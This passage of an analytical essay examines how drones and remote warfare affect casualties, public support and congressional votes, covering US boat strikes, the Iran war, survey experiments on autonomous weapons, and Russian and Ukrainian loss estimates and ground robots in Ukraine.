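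Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* objects that, by making this argument, the administration concedes that the people on the boats posed no immediate threat. The administration also claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, to justify killing people whom the coast guard would normally arrest, while denying that there were hostilities, to avoid a vote. Koh had taken both positions about Libya too, but Gaddafi's army was clearly fighting a war. Paul Kahn's worry about riskless killing applies much more to the boat strikes than to most wars, because the smugglers did not endanger the drone crews or directly endanger anyone else.

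The Justice Department set out its legal justification for the boat strikes in a secret memo. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* reports that members of Congress could read the memo in November 2025, and that one senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything". The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, sued to have the memo published. A court rejected most of the government's grounds for secrecy, but the government was still contesting the case in November 2026.

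Congress came close to acting several times. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes by 51 votes to 48, in what the Marshall Independent (2025) called the first vote in Congress on the campaign. Todd Young, a Republican senator, objected that the text had no geographical limits and might have prevented attacks on terrorists in the Middle East. In December the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that "precise, limited strikes" needed no authorisation, according to CBS News. The same day the House rejected a resolution to prevent military action in Venezuela by 213 votes to 211, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Blocks Limits on Strikes Against Venezuela for Second Time* (2025).

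American forces raided Venezuela in January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. This operation did put Americans in danger, and five Republican senators joined the Democrats to advance another resolution. Two of the five changed their minds after Trump pressured them, and Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie to dismiss the resolution (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A week later, a similar resolution failed in the House on a tied vote (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

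The strikes on boats continued, and had killed 227 people after one year, according to Turse (2026) in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*. Voters had not demanded the strikes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November 2025, 29 percent of Americans supported killing suspected traffickers without involving a court, and 51 percent opposed it. But people can disapprove of a policy without caring enough to punish anyone for it, and no American families had lost soldiers in the campaign.

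### Iran, where some Americans died

The United States attacked Iran twice in less than a year, mainly from the air. In June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, American bombers and missiles hit three Iranian nuclear sites without losing anyone. Iran's government later said that more than 1,000 Iranians had died in the war, most of them in Israeli attacks. In a CNN poll, 56 percent of Americans opposed the American strikes. The Senate voted 53 to 47, nearly along party lines, to reject a resolution requiring congressional approval for further attacks (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*).

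The second war began on 28 February 2026 and was far larger. In April, the Pentagon said American forces had struck over 13,000 targets and lost 13 service members, according to The Free Press Journal. Crewed aircraft carried out much of the bombing, so this was not a drone war, but it shows how voters and legislators react when a government inflicts great damage while losing fairly few of its own soldiers.

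The Americans who died were often far from any attack on Iran. *17 US service members have died in the Iran war* (Boak, 2026) describes how an Iranian drone killed six soldiers from a supply unit at a port in Kuwait. They were working in a building that resembled a shipping container and had no defences. Six airmen died when their refuelling aircraft crashed in Iraq, and another service member died while disposing of explosives from a drone that had been shot down. Troops kept out of Iran were still in danger because Iran could reach the bases and ports that supported the bombing.

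By late October the Pentagon had counted 23 US military deaths in the Iran war, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 wounded (Frank, 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). The government's counting method became controversial. The White House had declared the original operation over on 5 May (Fox 11 Los Angeles, 2026, *Pentagon updates casualties*). When fighting resumed in July, the Pentagon moved four new deaths out of the Iran total and into a separate category, Fortune (2026) reported. The Intercept (2026) had already argued that the official figure of 413 casualties left out more than 200. If soldiers' deaths hurt a government politically, it can limit the damage by changing what it counts as well as by protecting soldiers.

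Congress voted repeatedly on whether to stop the war. These are some of the main votes on the boats, Venezuela and Iran:

| Date | Chamber | Subject | For limits | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate | Iran | 47 | 53 |
| October 2025 | Senate | Boat strikes | 48 | 51 |
| December 2025 | House | Venezuela | 211 | 213 |
| June 2026 | Senate | Iran | 50 | 48 |
| 15 September 2026 | House | Iran | 220 | 204 |
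| 24 September 2026 | Senate | Iran | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November 2026 | Senate | Iran | 48 | 51 |

The June 2026 vote completed the first resolution since 1973 in which both chambers directed a president to remove forces from hostilities (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). It had little practical effect. *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House said it had "no significance". Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, most lawyers have thought that Congress cannot bind the president with a concurrent resolution like this one, which doesn't go to him for signature. A joint resolution would bind him, but he can veto it, so opponents of a war would usually need two-thirds of both chambers.

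The votes hardly changed with the danger to Americans, mostly because of party loyalty. The Senate split 48 to 51 over boat strikes that put almost no Americans at risk, and 48 to 51 again in November 2026 over a war in which 23 Americans had died. Democrat John Fetterman and Republicans Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski crossed party lines in both votes, and Susan Collins joined the two Republicans in November.

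Republicans suffered sweeping defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November, which The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* attributes largely to frustration with the Iran war. Casualties alone can't explain the war's unpopularity, since John Mueller's equation for Vietnam would predict about 75 percent support after 888 dead and wounded. The war had also pushed up food and fuel prices, according to Zengerle's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) quotes a Democratic senator who put the cost to taxpayers at at least $47 billion.

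Kant thought citizens would be cautious about war because they would bear its burdens, including fighting and paying for it. Citizens largely no longer had to fight, but they still had to pay, because a war near the Strait of Hormuz raises petrol prices even for people with no ties to the military. Machines could have saved the 11 Americans killed by enemy fire, but the war would still have cost voters nearly as much. The boat strikes had no comparable effect on prices, so they come closer to the kind of force that critics of autonomous weapons fear.

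### What experiments add

Polls about real wars cannot show how much public reaction depends on risk to soldiers, because wars with few casualties also differ from other wars in their aims, length and cost. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the same story and compare the groups' answers. If only the weapon changes between versions, it explains any difference in support beyond chance.

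James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran experiments of this kind for *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a 2015 study published by the US Army War College, and expanded the work in a 2018 book. Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, which supports the first step of the threshold argument. But respondents who read that the government is sending ground troops may also expect a longer, more expensive war and a larger commitment. The story would have to hold those expectations constant to isolate the effect of soldiers' safety.

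In polls, Americans have supported autonomous weapons less than drone strikes. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 26 percent favoured them, while 58 percent of Americans in a 2015 Pew poll approved of drone strikes against extremists. Michael Horowitz suspected that questions asked without context exaggerated the opposition, so he added context in two survey experiments, reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so.

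In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka used an experiment with a large sample of Americans to test three worries that might explain the remaining dislike of autonomous weapons: that the weapons would make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that it is undignified to be killed by a machine. Attitudes depended mainly on whether people thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. There was limited evidence that concern for dignity mattered. If perceived errors are the main objection, opposition could fall quickly once the weapons became more accurate, or once governments persuaded people that they were.

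Taken together, the two studies suggest that people will accept a machine's choice of target if it saves their own soldiers and doesn't make more mistakes. But Horowitz mainly shows what happens when soldiers' safety depends on using the weapon, which it does not if a remotely controlled drone could do the job. An experiment that varied safety and autonomy separately would need four versions, and there are real weapons for each:

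| | A human chooses the target | The weapon selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers in danger** | Infantry attack | Warship's gun in automatic mode |
| **Soldiers safe** | Remotely controlled drone | Harpy |

Comparing the rows would show how much safety matters, and comparing the columns would show how much autonomy does. The comparisons would also show whether people dislike autonomy less when soldiers are in danger, as Horowitz's result suggests. The four weapons differ in too many other ways, so the researchers would have to invent a mission that each could carry out equally well.

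An experiment that didn't involve drones gives the clearest idea of how strongly Americans prefer their own soldiers' lives to those of foreign civilians. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war in which Iran had attacked an American warship. The president could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Fifty-six percent preferred the bomb when it was expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent still preferred it when the expected toll was two million.

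The respondents were answering a questionnaire about a scenario in which the bomb was certain to work. Real voters in 2026 turned against a war with Iran that had killed 23 Americans. Even so, the result is troubling for anyone who hopes that concern for foreign civilians will restrain governments once their own soldiers are safe. International law may restrain them a little more. In a 2016 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that legal criticism of drone strikes reduced American support for them, while arguments about whether the strikes worked had much less effect.

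### When the other side shoots down a drone

Even when the public supports using force, leaders still have to decide whether to use it and how to respond if something goes wrong. Erik Lin-Greenberg studied the second decision in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of national security professionals the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Groups that lost a drone responded with less force. A separate survey experiment produced a similar result.

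Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint". The explanation is partly emotional, since nobody is grieving or demanding revenge, and partly practical, since leaders can replace the drone and have less reason to think the enemy will ignore a mild response. The games are more realistic than a questionnaire because the players had to argue with one another and agree on a plan. But they knew it was a game, and no real president's reputation depended on their choice.

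A soldier's death makes restraint harder to defend at home than the loss of a drone does, and actual incidents mostly fit this pattern. In 2019, Trump decided not to strike Iran over a lost surveillance drone. When a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and brought it down, the United States protested and kept flying. In January 2024, however, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria a few days later. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the opponent.

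In a later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make military operations more frequent but less likely to grow into larger wars. Because a government using drones risks little, it has one less reason not to launch a mission and one less reason to retaliate if the mission fails.

Suppose a country flies 10 risky missions a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 10 percent chance of starting serious fighting. On average, one mission a year will do so. If drones cut the chance to 4 percent but the country flies twice as many missions, the average falls to 0.8. If it flies three times as many, the average rises to 1.2. The war games concern the chance that a single incident escalates, so they cannot show how many more missions a government will launch.

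They also cover only how the owner of a lost drone responds. The owner can stay calm, but a country whose people a drone has killed has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb. Iran responded to an air war by firing at American bases across the region. Restraint is most likely when both sides lose only machines, or when the weaker side cannot hit back.

### Threats that cost little to carry out

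A government might not have to use drones so often if they made its threats more convincing, but the usual theory suggests they make threats less convincing. A state shows that it is serious by doing something expensive that a bluffing state would not do, such as moving an army to the border. Sending a drone does little to show this, which is why Gartzke thinks a government that risks only machines looks half-hearted.

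In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), Amy Zegart disputes the idea that drone threats lack credibility because they put no soldiers at risk. She argues that credibility also depends on whether a state would want to carry out its threat. An opponent may doubt that a democracy will send thousands of soldiers to their deaths over a minor dispute, but has less reason to doubt that it will keep sending drones for years. She adds that drones can punish particular people precisely, which may frighten the leaders who decide whether to give in. She surveyed 259 military officers from outside the United States and found that they thought costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones might show resolve in ways theorists had overlooked.

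Zegart and Gartzke may both be right about different threats. A state can easily convince a militia leader that it will keep trying to kill him. Convincing a government that it would fight a long ground war is harder, and sending drones instead of soldiers may strengthen that government's doubt. Zegart's survey measured what officers believed about hypothetical threats. Those beliefs are useful to know because officers advise the governments that receive threats, but the survey includes no cases of anyone backing down.

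A believable threat can also fail. After the first few boat strikes, no smuggler in the Caribbean could have doubted that the United States was willing to kill him, but the military was still finding boats to destroy a year later. The men on board may have been too poor to refuse the work, and the strikes did not endanger the people who hired them. Threats that put few of a government's own soldiers at risk could even make force more common, because a government that expects to be believed may make more demands, some of which it will have to enforce.

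### Whether states with drones start more wars

No study has shown whether owning drones makes a state start more wars. The experiments show that drones raise support for an imagined attack, and the war games show that losing a drone provokes less anger. Neither method tracks what governments decide about war after they buy drones.

Comparing states with and without armed drones would not show whether drones make war more likely. Governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy them, so owners would fight more wars even if drones had no effect. Wars between states are also rare, which leaves few cases to study, and drones have changed so much since 2011 that a result from the Predator years might not apply to cheap attack drones. A better comparison would need states that got drones for reasons unrelated to their plans for war, perhaps because a supplier changed its export rules. It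 would also need to include disputes in which a government considered force and decided against it, though such decisions are often secret.

Counting only wars would miss some of the most important effects of drones. In Libya, America's allies flew the great majority of the strike missions, using crewed aircraft, so the war would probably have happened without drones. In the Caribbean, drones replaced police work by the coast guard, which had been stopping and arresting suspected smugglers for decades.

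## Who dies in a war of mass drones, 2020 to 2026

The people American drones attacked in Libya and the Caribbean could barely reach the forces attacking them. When armies fight each other for territory, soldiers on both sides are still exposed to attack because they have to take and hold the ground.

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. Azerbaijan had Turkish drones armed with guided munitions, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. These weapons destroyed much of the air defence, armour and artillery of the Armenian side, which had few drones of its own. Azerbaijan won, but its government listed about 2,900 dead soldiers and Armenia's counted about 3,800 on the Armenian side, a ratio of only 1.3 Armenian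 deaths for each Azerbaijani one. The drone crews were fairly safe, but the infantry were still in danger when they climbed wooded slopes to capture the town of Shusha.

In Ukraine both sides have drones, and in far larger numbers.

### From search to impact

An attack near the front usually takes two drones. The first is a surveillance drone, often a small quadcopter, which hovers over a stretch of ground and streams video to a command post, using a thermal camera at night. When something moves, the people watching rely heavily on its location to work out what it is, since most civilians have left the area and few Ukrainian soldiers should be on the Russian side of the line. Where the two sides' positions are mixed, they have to check with neighbouring units.

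A second crew then launches a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, fast aircraft carrying explosives. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera view, while a colleague watches the surveillance video and directs him to the target. A ten-kilometre flight takes around ten minutes, so a walking soldier may reach cover before the drone arrives.

The last few hundred metres of a drone's flight are often the hardest. Jammers near the target drown out the radio signal, and hills and trees block it as the drone descends, so the pilot's picture breaks up when he needs it most. Crews switch frequencies or fly a relay drone overhead, and the other side adjusts its jammers in response.

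Radio jammers have no effect on drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it, which carries the picture back to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. But the spool is heavy, so the drone is slower or carries less explosive, and the cable can snag on a branch and snap.

The other solution is automatic guidance, which takes over for the last stretch once the pilot has marked the target. Afterwards the surveillance drone films the result, and the crew may send another drone.

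### How much the software does

In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that year that automatic guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, guidance reduces the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to between one and two. Each drone still has its own pilot, but the pilot gets about five times as many hits from the same number of flights. For an army short of pilots, that is almost as useful as letting one person fly several drones.

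If most drones had worked this well in 2026, they should have caused many more casualties than before. But ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) shows that the Ukrainian defence ministry's monthly count of Russians hit by drones stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September. Either few drones had reliable guidance, or the Russians got better at hiding from drones and shooting them down.

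Axe (2026) writes in *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* that Ukraine uses 25,000 drones a day and kills or wounds 2,000 Russians a day with them, or one casualty for every 12 or 13 drones. This ratio is not a hit rate, since many drones attack vehicles, shelters or other drones.

Even with automatic guidance, the pilot chooses the target. If no more than 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, as the head of Ark Robotics estimated, humans chose nearly all the people drones killed in Ukraine. We can therefore learn a lot from the war about fighting by remote control, but much less about letting machines choose whom to attack.

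### The kill zone and the hunt for operators

Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said the kill zone reached 20 kilometres by September 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). He said Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because much cheaper drones would spot and hit them. Attackers mostly come on foot, alone or in very small groups, and some ride motorcycles.

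Defenders have to cross the kill zone too. Rushton writes that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides. Suppose a soldier walks the last ten kilometres to his trench, and each kilometre carries a 2 percent risk that a drone will hit him. His chance of arriving unhurt is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. If he survives his time in the trench, he has to walk back, and his chance of getting through both journeys unhurt is about 67 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but the example shows how a soldier who never attacks can still be in great danger, and why commanders leave men in forward positions for weeks or months.

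Drone crews are safer than infantry, but most of them work inside the kill zone because small FPV drones have a short range and their radio links work best with an antenna fairly close to the front. Each side listens for the other's radio signals, follows returning drones to their launch sites, and watches for antennas and for vehicles that keep visiting the same cellar. It then attacks with drones, artillery or heavy glide bombs dropped from aircraft. In 2024, Russia set up Rubikon, a specialist drone formation whose units prioritized hunting Ukrainian drone crews and cutting their supplies.

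Drone crews are attractive targets because killing an experienced pilot prevents dozens of later attacks, and his replacement needs training and practice. An operator's life now has more military value to both armies than a rifleman's, so the enemy tries harder to kill him.

Crews can reduce the risk by moving the antenna away from their shelter or by controlling the drone over the internet from much farther back. Fibre-optic drones don't give off the radio signals that direction finders detect, although a cable glinting in the sun can lead back to the crew. Even when the pilot is far away, somebody usually has to attach the explosives and position the drone for take-off.

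A drone operator in Ukraine is in far more danger than someone steering a Predator from Nevada. The operator in Ukraine resembles the sniper in the debate about riskless killing, who is safe from the man he shoots but not from that man's army. Arguments that depend on one side facing no danger do not apply to this war.

### Counting the Russian dead

Ukraine's General Staff reports Russian casualties daily. Its total for September 2026 was 46,230, and the defence ministry attributed 32,739 casualties that month to drones, equal to 71 percent of the General Staff's total. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) reports that the General Staff's monthly figure rose to a record 54,400 in October and to 68,104 in November. The defence ministry's count of drone casualties for the year reached 302,000 by 25 October.

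For the drone count, crews record each hit on video, and a government technology agency checks it. Units earn points for verified hits, which gives them a reason to film everything and perhaps to claim too much. A video can show a drone exploding beside a man without showing whether he died, and two drones may hit the same man. The General Staff's total is an estimate that combines the killed, wounded, missing and captured, and it stood at 1,528,970 on 27 September (Nowakowsky, 2026, *Over 258,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*). Accounts differ on whether the monthly figures include lightly wounded soldiers, who may soon return to the front.

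Russia has published almost no figures to compare with these claims. According to PBS, its defence ministry last gave a death toll in September 2022, when it admitted to just under 6,000 dead.

Journalists have therefore built their own counts. Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, works with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers to collect names from obituaries, relatives' posts and local officials. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) lists 286,000 dead by 6 November. This is a minimum, because many families never post anything and many bodies still lie between the front lines.

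That month, hackers broke into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, and gave journalists a much better source: its death records. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) says its staff reduced 29.7 million entries, along with 15 million newer ones, to about 11.7 million separate deaths from all causes. The records contain no names. According to The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026), the journalists identified military deaths by where and how people had died, and whether the record mentioned military service. They also checked the leak against their list of names, court rulings and inheritance records, and concluded that it was genuine.

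Mediazona and its partner Meduza used a leak from Russia's federal statistics agency to find at least 490,000 registered deaths of Russian soldiers by the end of September 2026. Other outlets that studied the leak put the number between 474,000 and 499,000, according to Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026).

These figures include only the deaths that officials had registered. A soldier whose body is not recovered is first listed as missing, and his death may enter the records years later. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024. The outlets used statistical models to estimate the deaths not yet registered, and these estimates differ more than the registered counts. iStories estimated a total of 611,000, excluding everyone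 a court had declared dead. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 670,000, and Meduza over 720,000.

The leak makes Ukraine's totals more believable. If about 700,000 Russian soldiers had died by September, the General Staff's figure of 1.53 million casualties cannot be greatly exaggerated, since an army normally has more wounded than dead. Together, the two figures imply that 46 percent of Russian casualties died, whereas armies in other recent wars have usually had at least three wounded for each soldier killed. President Zelensky has said that Russia has about as many killed as wounded, while Ukraine has five or six wounded for each death, according to Channel 24's *Меньше, чем в России* (2026).

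The kill zone could explain a good part of Russia's high death rate. A man with a wounded leg may be 15 kilometres from the nearest ambulance, and anyone who comes to carry him will attract drones. A drone crew may also attack him again, although the law of war protects soldiers whose injuries have put them out of the fight. But Ukrainian soldiers also have to cross a kill zone, so if Zelensky's figures are right, Russian commanders must also be doing much less to rescue their wounded.

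### Ukraine's losses and the ratio

Ukraine is almost as secretive about its own dead. In February 2026 Zelensky said that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed and many more were missing, The Kyiv Independent reports. In July he gave figures of about 50,000 for Ukraine and about 700,000 for Russia, according to Vgorode's *Зеленський озвучив втрати України та Росії у війні*. A cumulative death toll cannot fall, so the July figure for Ukraine was at best a loose approximation.

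Outside estimates are at least twice as high. CSIS put Ukrainian deaths at 100,000 to 140,000 by December 2025, out of 500,000 to 600,000 casualties. In February 2026, the BBC put deaths at 200,000. UALosses, a project that collects the names of Ukrainian soldiers, lists almost 100,000 killed and nearly as many missing, according to Radio Svoboda's *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб*. Drones make it hard to recover Ukrainian bodies too, and without a body the authorities cannot do a DNA test.

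The fairest ratio comes from comparing counts that use similar methods:

| Basis | Russian dead | Ukrainian dead | Russians per Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, to December 2025 | 325,000 | 100,000–140,000 | 2.3–3.3 |
| Names from public sources | 286,000 | almost 100,000 | about 2.9 |
| Estimates that include the missing | 611,000–720,000 | about 200,000 | 3.1–3.6 |
| Zelensky, July 2026 | about 700,000 | about 50,000 | 14 |

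The independent figures suggest that between two and four Russian soldiers have died for each Ukrainian. The ratio in the third row may be a little too high, because its Ukrainian figure is several months older than its Russian one. PBS reports that CSIS drew on Mediazona's data, so its estimate is not fully independent of the journalists' count. CSIS estimated a ratio of 2 or 2.5 to 1 for killed and wounded together. Its total of 1.2 million Russian casualties by the end of 2025, reported by DW, is very close to the General Staff's.

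Dividing 720,000 by Zelensky's 50,000 would be a mistake, because it compares a full estimate of Russian dead with a very low official count of Ukrainian dead. Dividing Mediazona's 286,000 names by the BBC's 200,000 would also be a mistake, because it compares an incomplete count of Russian dead with a full estimate of Ukrainian dead.

The ratio may have become much more lopsided by autumn 2026. In October Zelensky claimed that seven to ten Russians were dying for each Ukrainian, according to TSN's *Зеленський назвав співвідношення втрат РФ та України у війні* (2026), and that Russia was losing about 43,000 soldiers a month. If half of those died, as he says, his ratio implies roughly 2,150 to 3,070 Ukrainian deaths a month. CSIS's estimate implies about the same monthly average for the war up to December 2025. The BBC's figure implies more than 4,000 a month, which would lower the ratio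 to about five Russian deaths for each Ukrainian one. Zelensky's claim is far too high for the whole war but could be true of recent months, though that depends on an unusually large share of Russian casualties dying.

A ratio of three or four to one is also less favourable to Ukraine than it sounds, because Russia had about 145 million people before the invasion and Ukraine about 41 million. If 700,000 Russians and 200,000 Ukrainians have died, each country has lost about one in 200 of its people.

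### Whom Russia sends, and whether it can replace them

Russia has been selective about which of its soldiers it puts at risk. President Putin promised in March 2022 that conscripts would not fight in Ukraine. Some did, but only about 350 of the 286,000 Russian dead whom Mediazona has identified by name were conscripts. Conscript deaths rose sharply after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region, where conscripts were serving, in August 2024. Mediazona also found that at least 668 more of the dead had signed a contract during their compulsory service, and it reports growing pressure on conscripts to sign.

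Most new soldiers either sign contracts for large payments or come from prisons. The state can present their deaths as the result of a choice, while a conscript's parents can ask why the state broke its promise. A conscript's death may be the same military loss as a volunteer's, but it is more damaging politically. This difference helps explain how a government that worries about public reaction has been able to lose so many men.

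This works only while enough men sign up. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that about 420,000 people signed army contracts in 2025, or 35,000 a month. The General Staff counted 449,404 Russian casualties from January to November 2026, or nearly 41,000 a month. Russia does not have to replace every casualty, because some of the wounded return to their units. At that average, 35,000 recruits a month would be too few only if more than 86 percent of casualties were permanent losses. In November, when there were 68,104 casualties, the threshold was 51 percent. The army was shrinking that month if half of Russian casualties die and some of the wounded never recover.

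The General Staff said that Russia lost more troops in October than it could replace. In late November UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that recruitment had fallen. Zelensky warned in August that Russia planned to mobilise around 300,000 people after its September elections (Powers, 2026, *Russia suffers record troop losses in October, its worst month*). By early November Moscow had announced only its usual autumn call-up, of 120,000 conscripts. A forced mobilisation would solve the shortage of men, but it would draw on the people whose deaths do the most political damage.

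### Drones or attacking?

Russia has done most of the attacking in this war, and attackers have often lost more soldiers than defenders, with or without drones. So Ukraine's favourable ratio doesn't by itself show that its drones are better.

In August 2023, when FPV drones were still fairly scarce, American officials told the *New York Times* that up to 120,000 Russians and close to 70,000 Ukrainians had died, or about 1.7 Russians for every Ukrainian. That is a rough baseline from before drones dominated the front. CSIS's ratio for the war up to the end of 2025 is 2.3 to 3.3. The rise fits the idea that drones have helped Ukraine more than Russia, but Ukraine was on the offensive in the summer of 2023 and mostly defended in the two years afterwards, which would also have raised the ratio.

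The official Ukrainian counts for 2026 suggest that attacking mattered a great deal in the autumn:

| 2026 | All Russian casualties | From drones | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–August | 280,670 | 241,172 | 86% |
| September | 46,230 | 32,739 | 71% |
| October | 54,400 | about 34,500 | about 63% |

The October drone figure is extrapolated from the defence ministry's count for the first 25 days. Total casualties rose by 18 percent from September to October, while casualties from drones rose by only about 5 percent. Much of the increase must have come from artillery, bombs, mines and gunfire, or from drone strikes that the ministry had not yet verified.

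Drones remained just as important, however. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, counted 13,468 Russians hit in September and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Both figures were 29 percent of the General Staff's total for the month, and the branch's drones hit more men as Russia exposed more of them.

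Russia was then pushing hard towards Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region. The Azov Corps, which defends part of that sector, blamed the scale of Russian losses partly on orders to capture a place by a fixed date. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging* (Rushton, 2026) quotes the corps as saying that an officer with such a deadline "loses the ability to stop an unsuccessful attack". Peace talks had resumed, and the corps thought Moscow wanted to show territorial gains. But Russian forces gave up more ground than they took for a second month running, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia had lost the initiative across most of the front, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

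Comparing sectors could separate the two effects. Suppose attacking multiplies either army's relative losses by *k*, and Ukraine's other advantages, including its drones, multiply Russian losses per Ukrainian loss by *u*. That ratio is then *u* × *k* where Russia attacks and *u* ÷ *k* where Ukraine attacks. In *Killing At Least 10 Russians For Every Soldier They Lose*, Axe (2026) puts the ratio near Dobropillia at 10 or more. If it were 10 there and 2.5 in a sector where Ukraine attacks, *u* would be 5 and *k* would be 2, and Ukraine's own advantages would matter more. If it were 0.4 in the second sector, *u* would be 2 and *k* would be 5, and most of the difference would come from attacking.

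Ukraine was attacking in such a sector that autumn. Meduza reported in *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) that Ukrainian troops pushed a Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres north of the Siverskyi Donets river over several months, and were still attacking near Lyman in December. But Ukraine does not publish its losses there, so the second ratio is missing.

Even with good figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of drones from the effect of attacking, because drones make attacking more dangerous. An infantryman in a covered dugout is hard to find, while one crossing a field is visible for kilometres. If both armies had equally good drones, the one that attacked would still lose more men than it would have without drones. Some of the losses that seem to come from attacking are therefore a result of drones, and a commander could avoid many of them by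 calling off the attack.

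## Robots in place of infantry, and prices put on soldiers, 2024 to 2026

Ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies and evacuate the wounded far more than they do any other infantry job. A commander can call off an attack but not these trips, because soldiers in forward positions need water, food, batteries and ammunition even on days when nobody attacks, and somebody has to bring the wounded back.

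The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the monthly figure had reached 31,398 by October. Until May, the growth came from more units using robots. Bidochko writes that the number of these units rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, so the average unit ran a little over 60 missions in each of those months, or about two a day.

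The 3rd Assault Brigade has its own battalion of ground robots. About 95 percent of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. The robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each would need 6,000 to 7,500 trips on foot to move 300 tons. The brigade says robots now carry all of its wounded and dead off the battlefield.

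Ukraine is short of infantry. In *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026), commanders say front-line units are at 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said in January that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million men were evading mobilisation. In *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, Bidochko (2026) argues that most armies with Soviet roots investigate every lost vehicle but treat people as a renewable supply, and that Ukraine has reversed this.

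Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is probably not the whole explanation, because Russia has more soldiers and uses ground robots too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says drones struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 up to mid-September (*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). By late November the Ukrainian count for the year had passed 4,000, although the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). Ukraine says these losses force Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead. If so, Russian commanders also prefer to risk robots rather than soldiers when they have robots available.

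### Attacks without infantry

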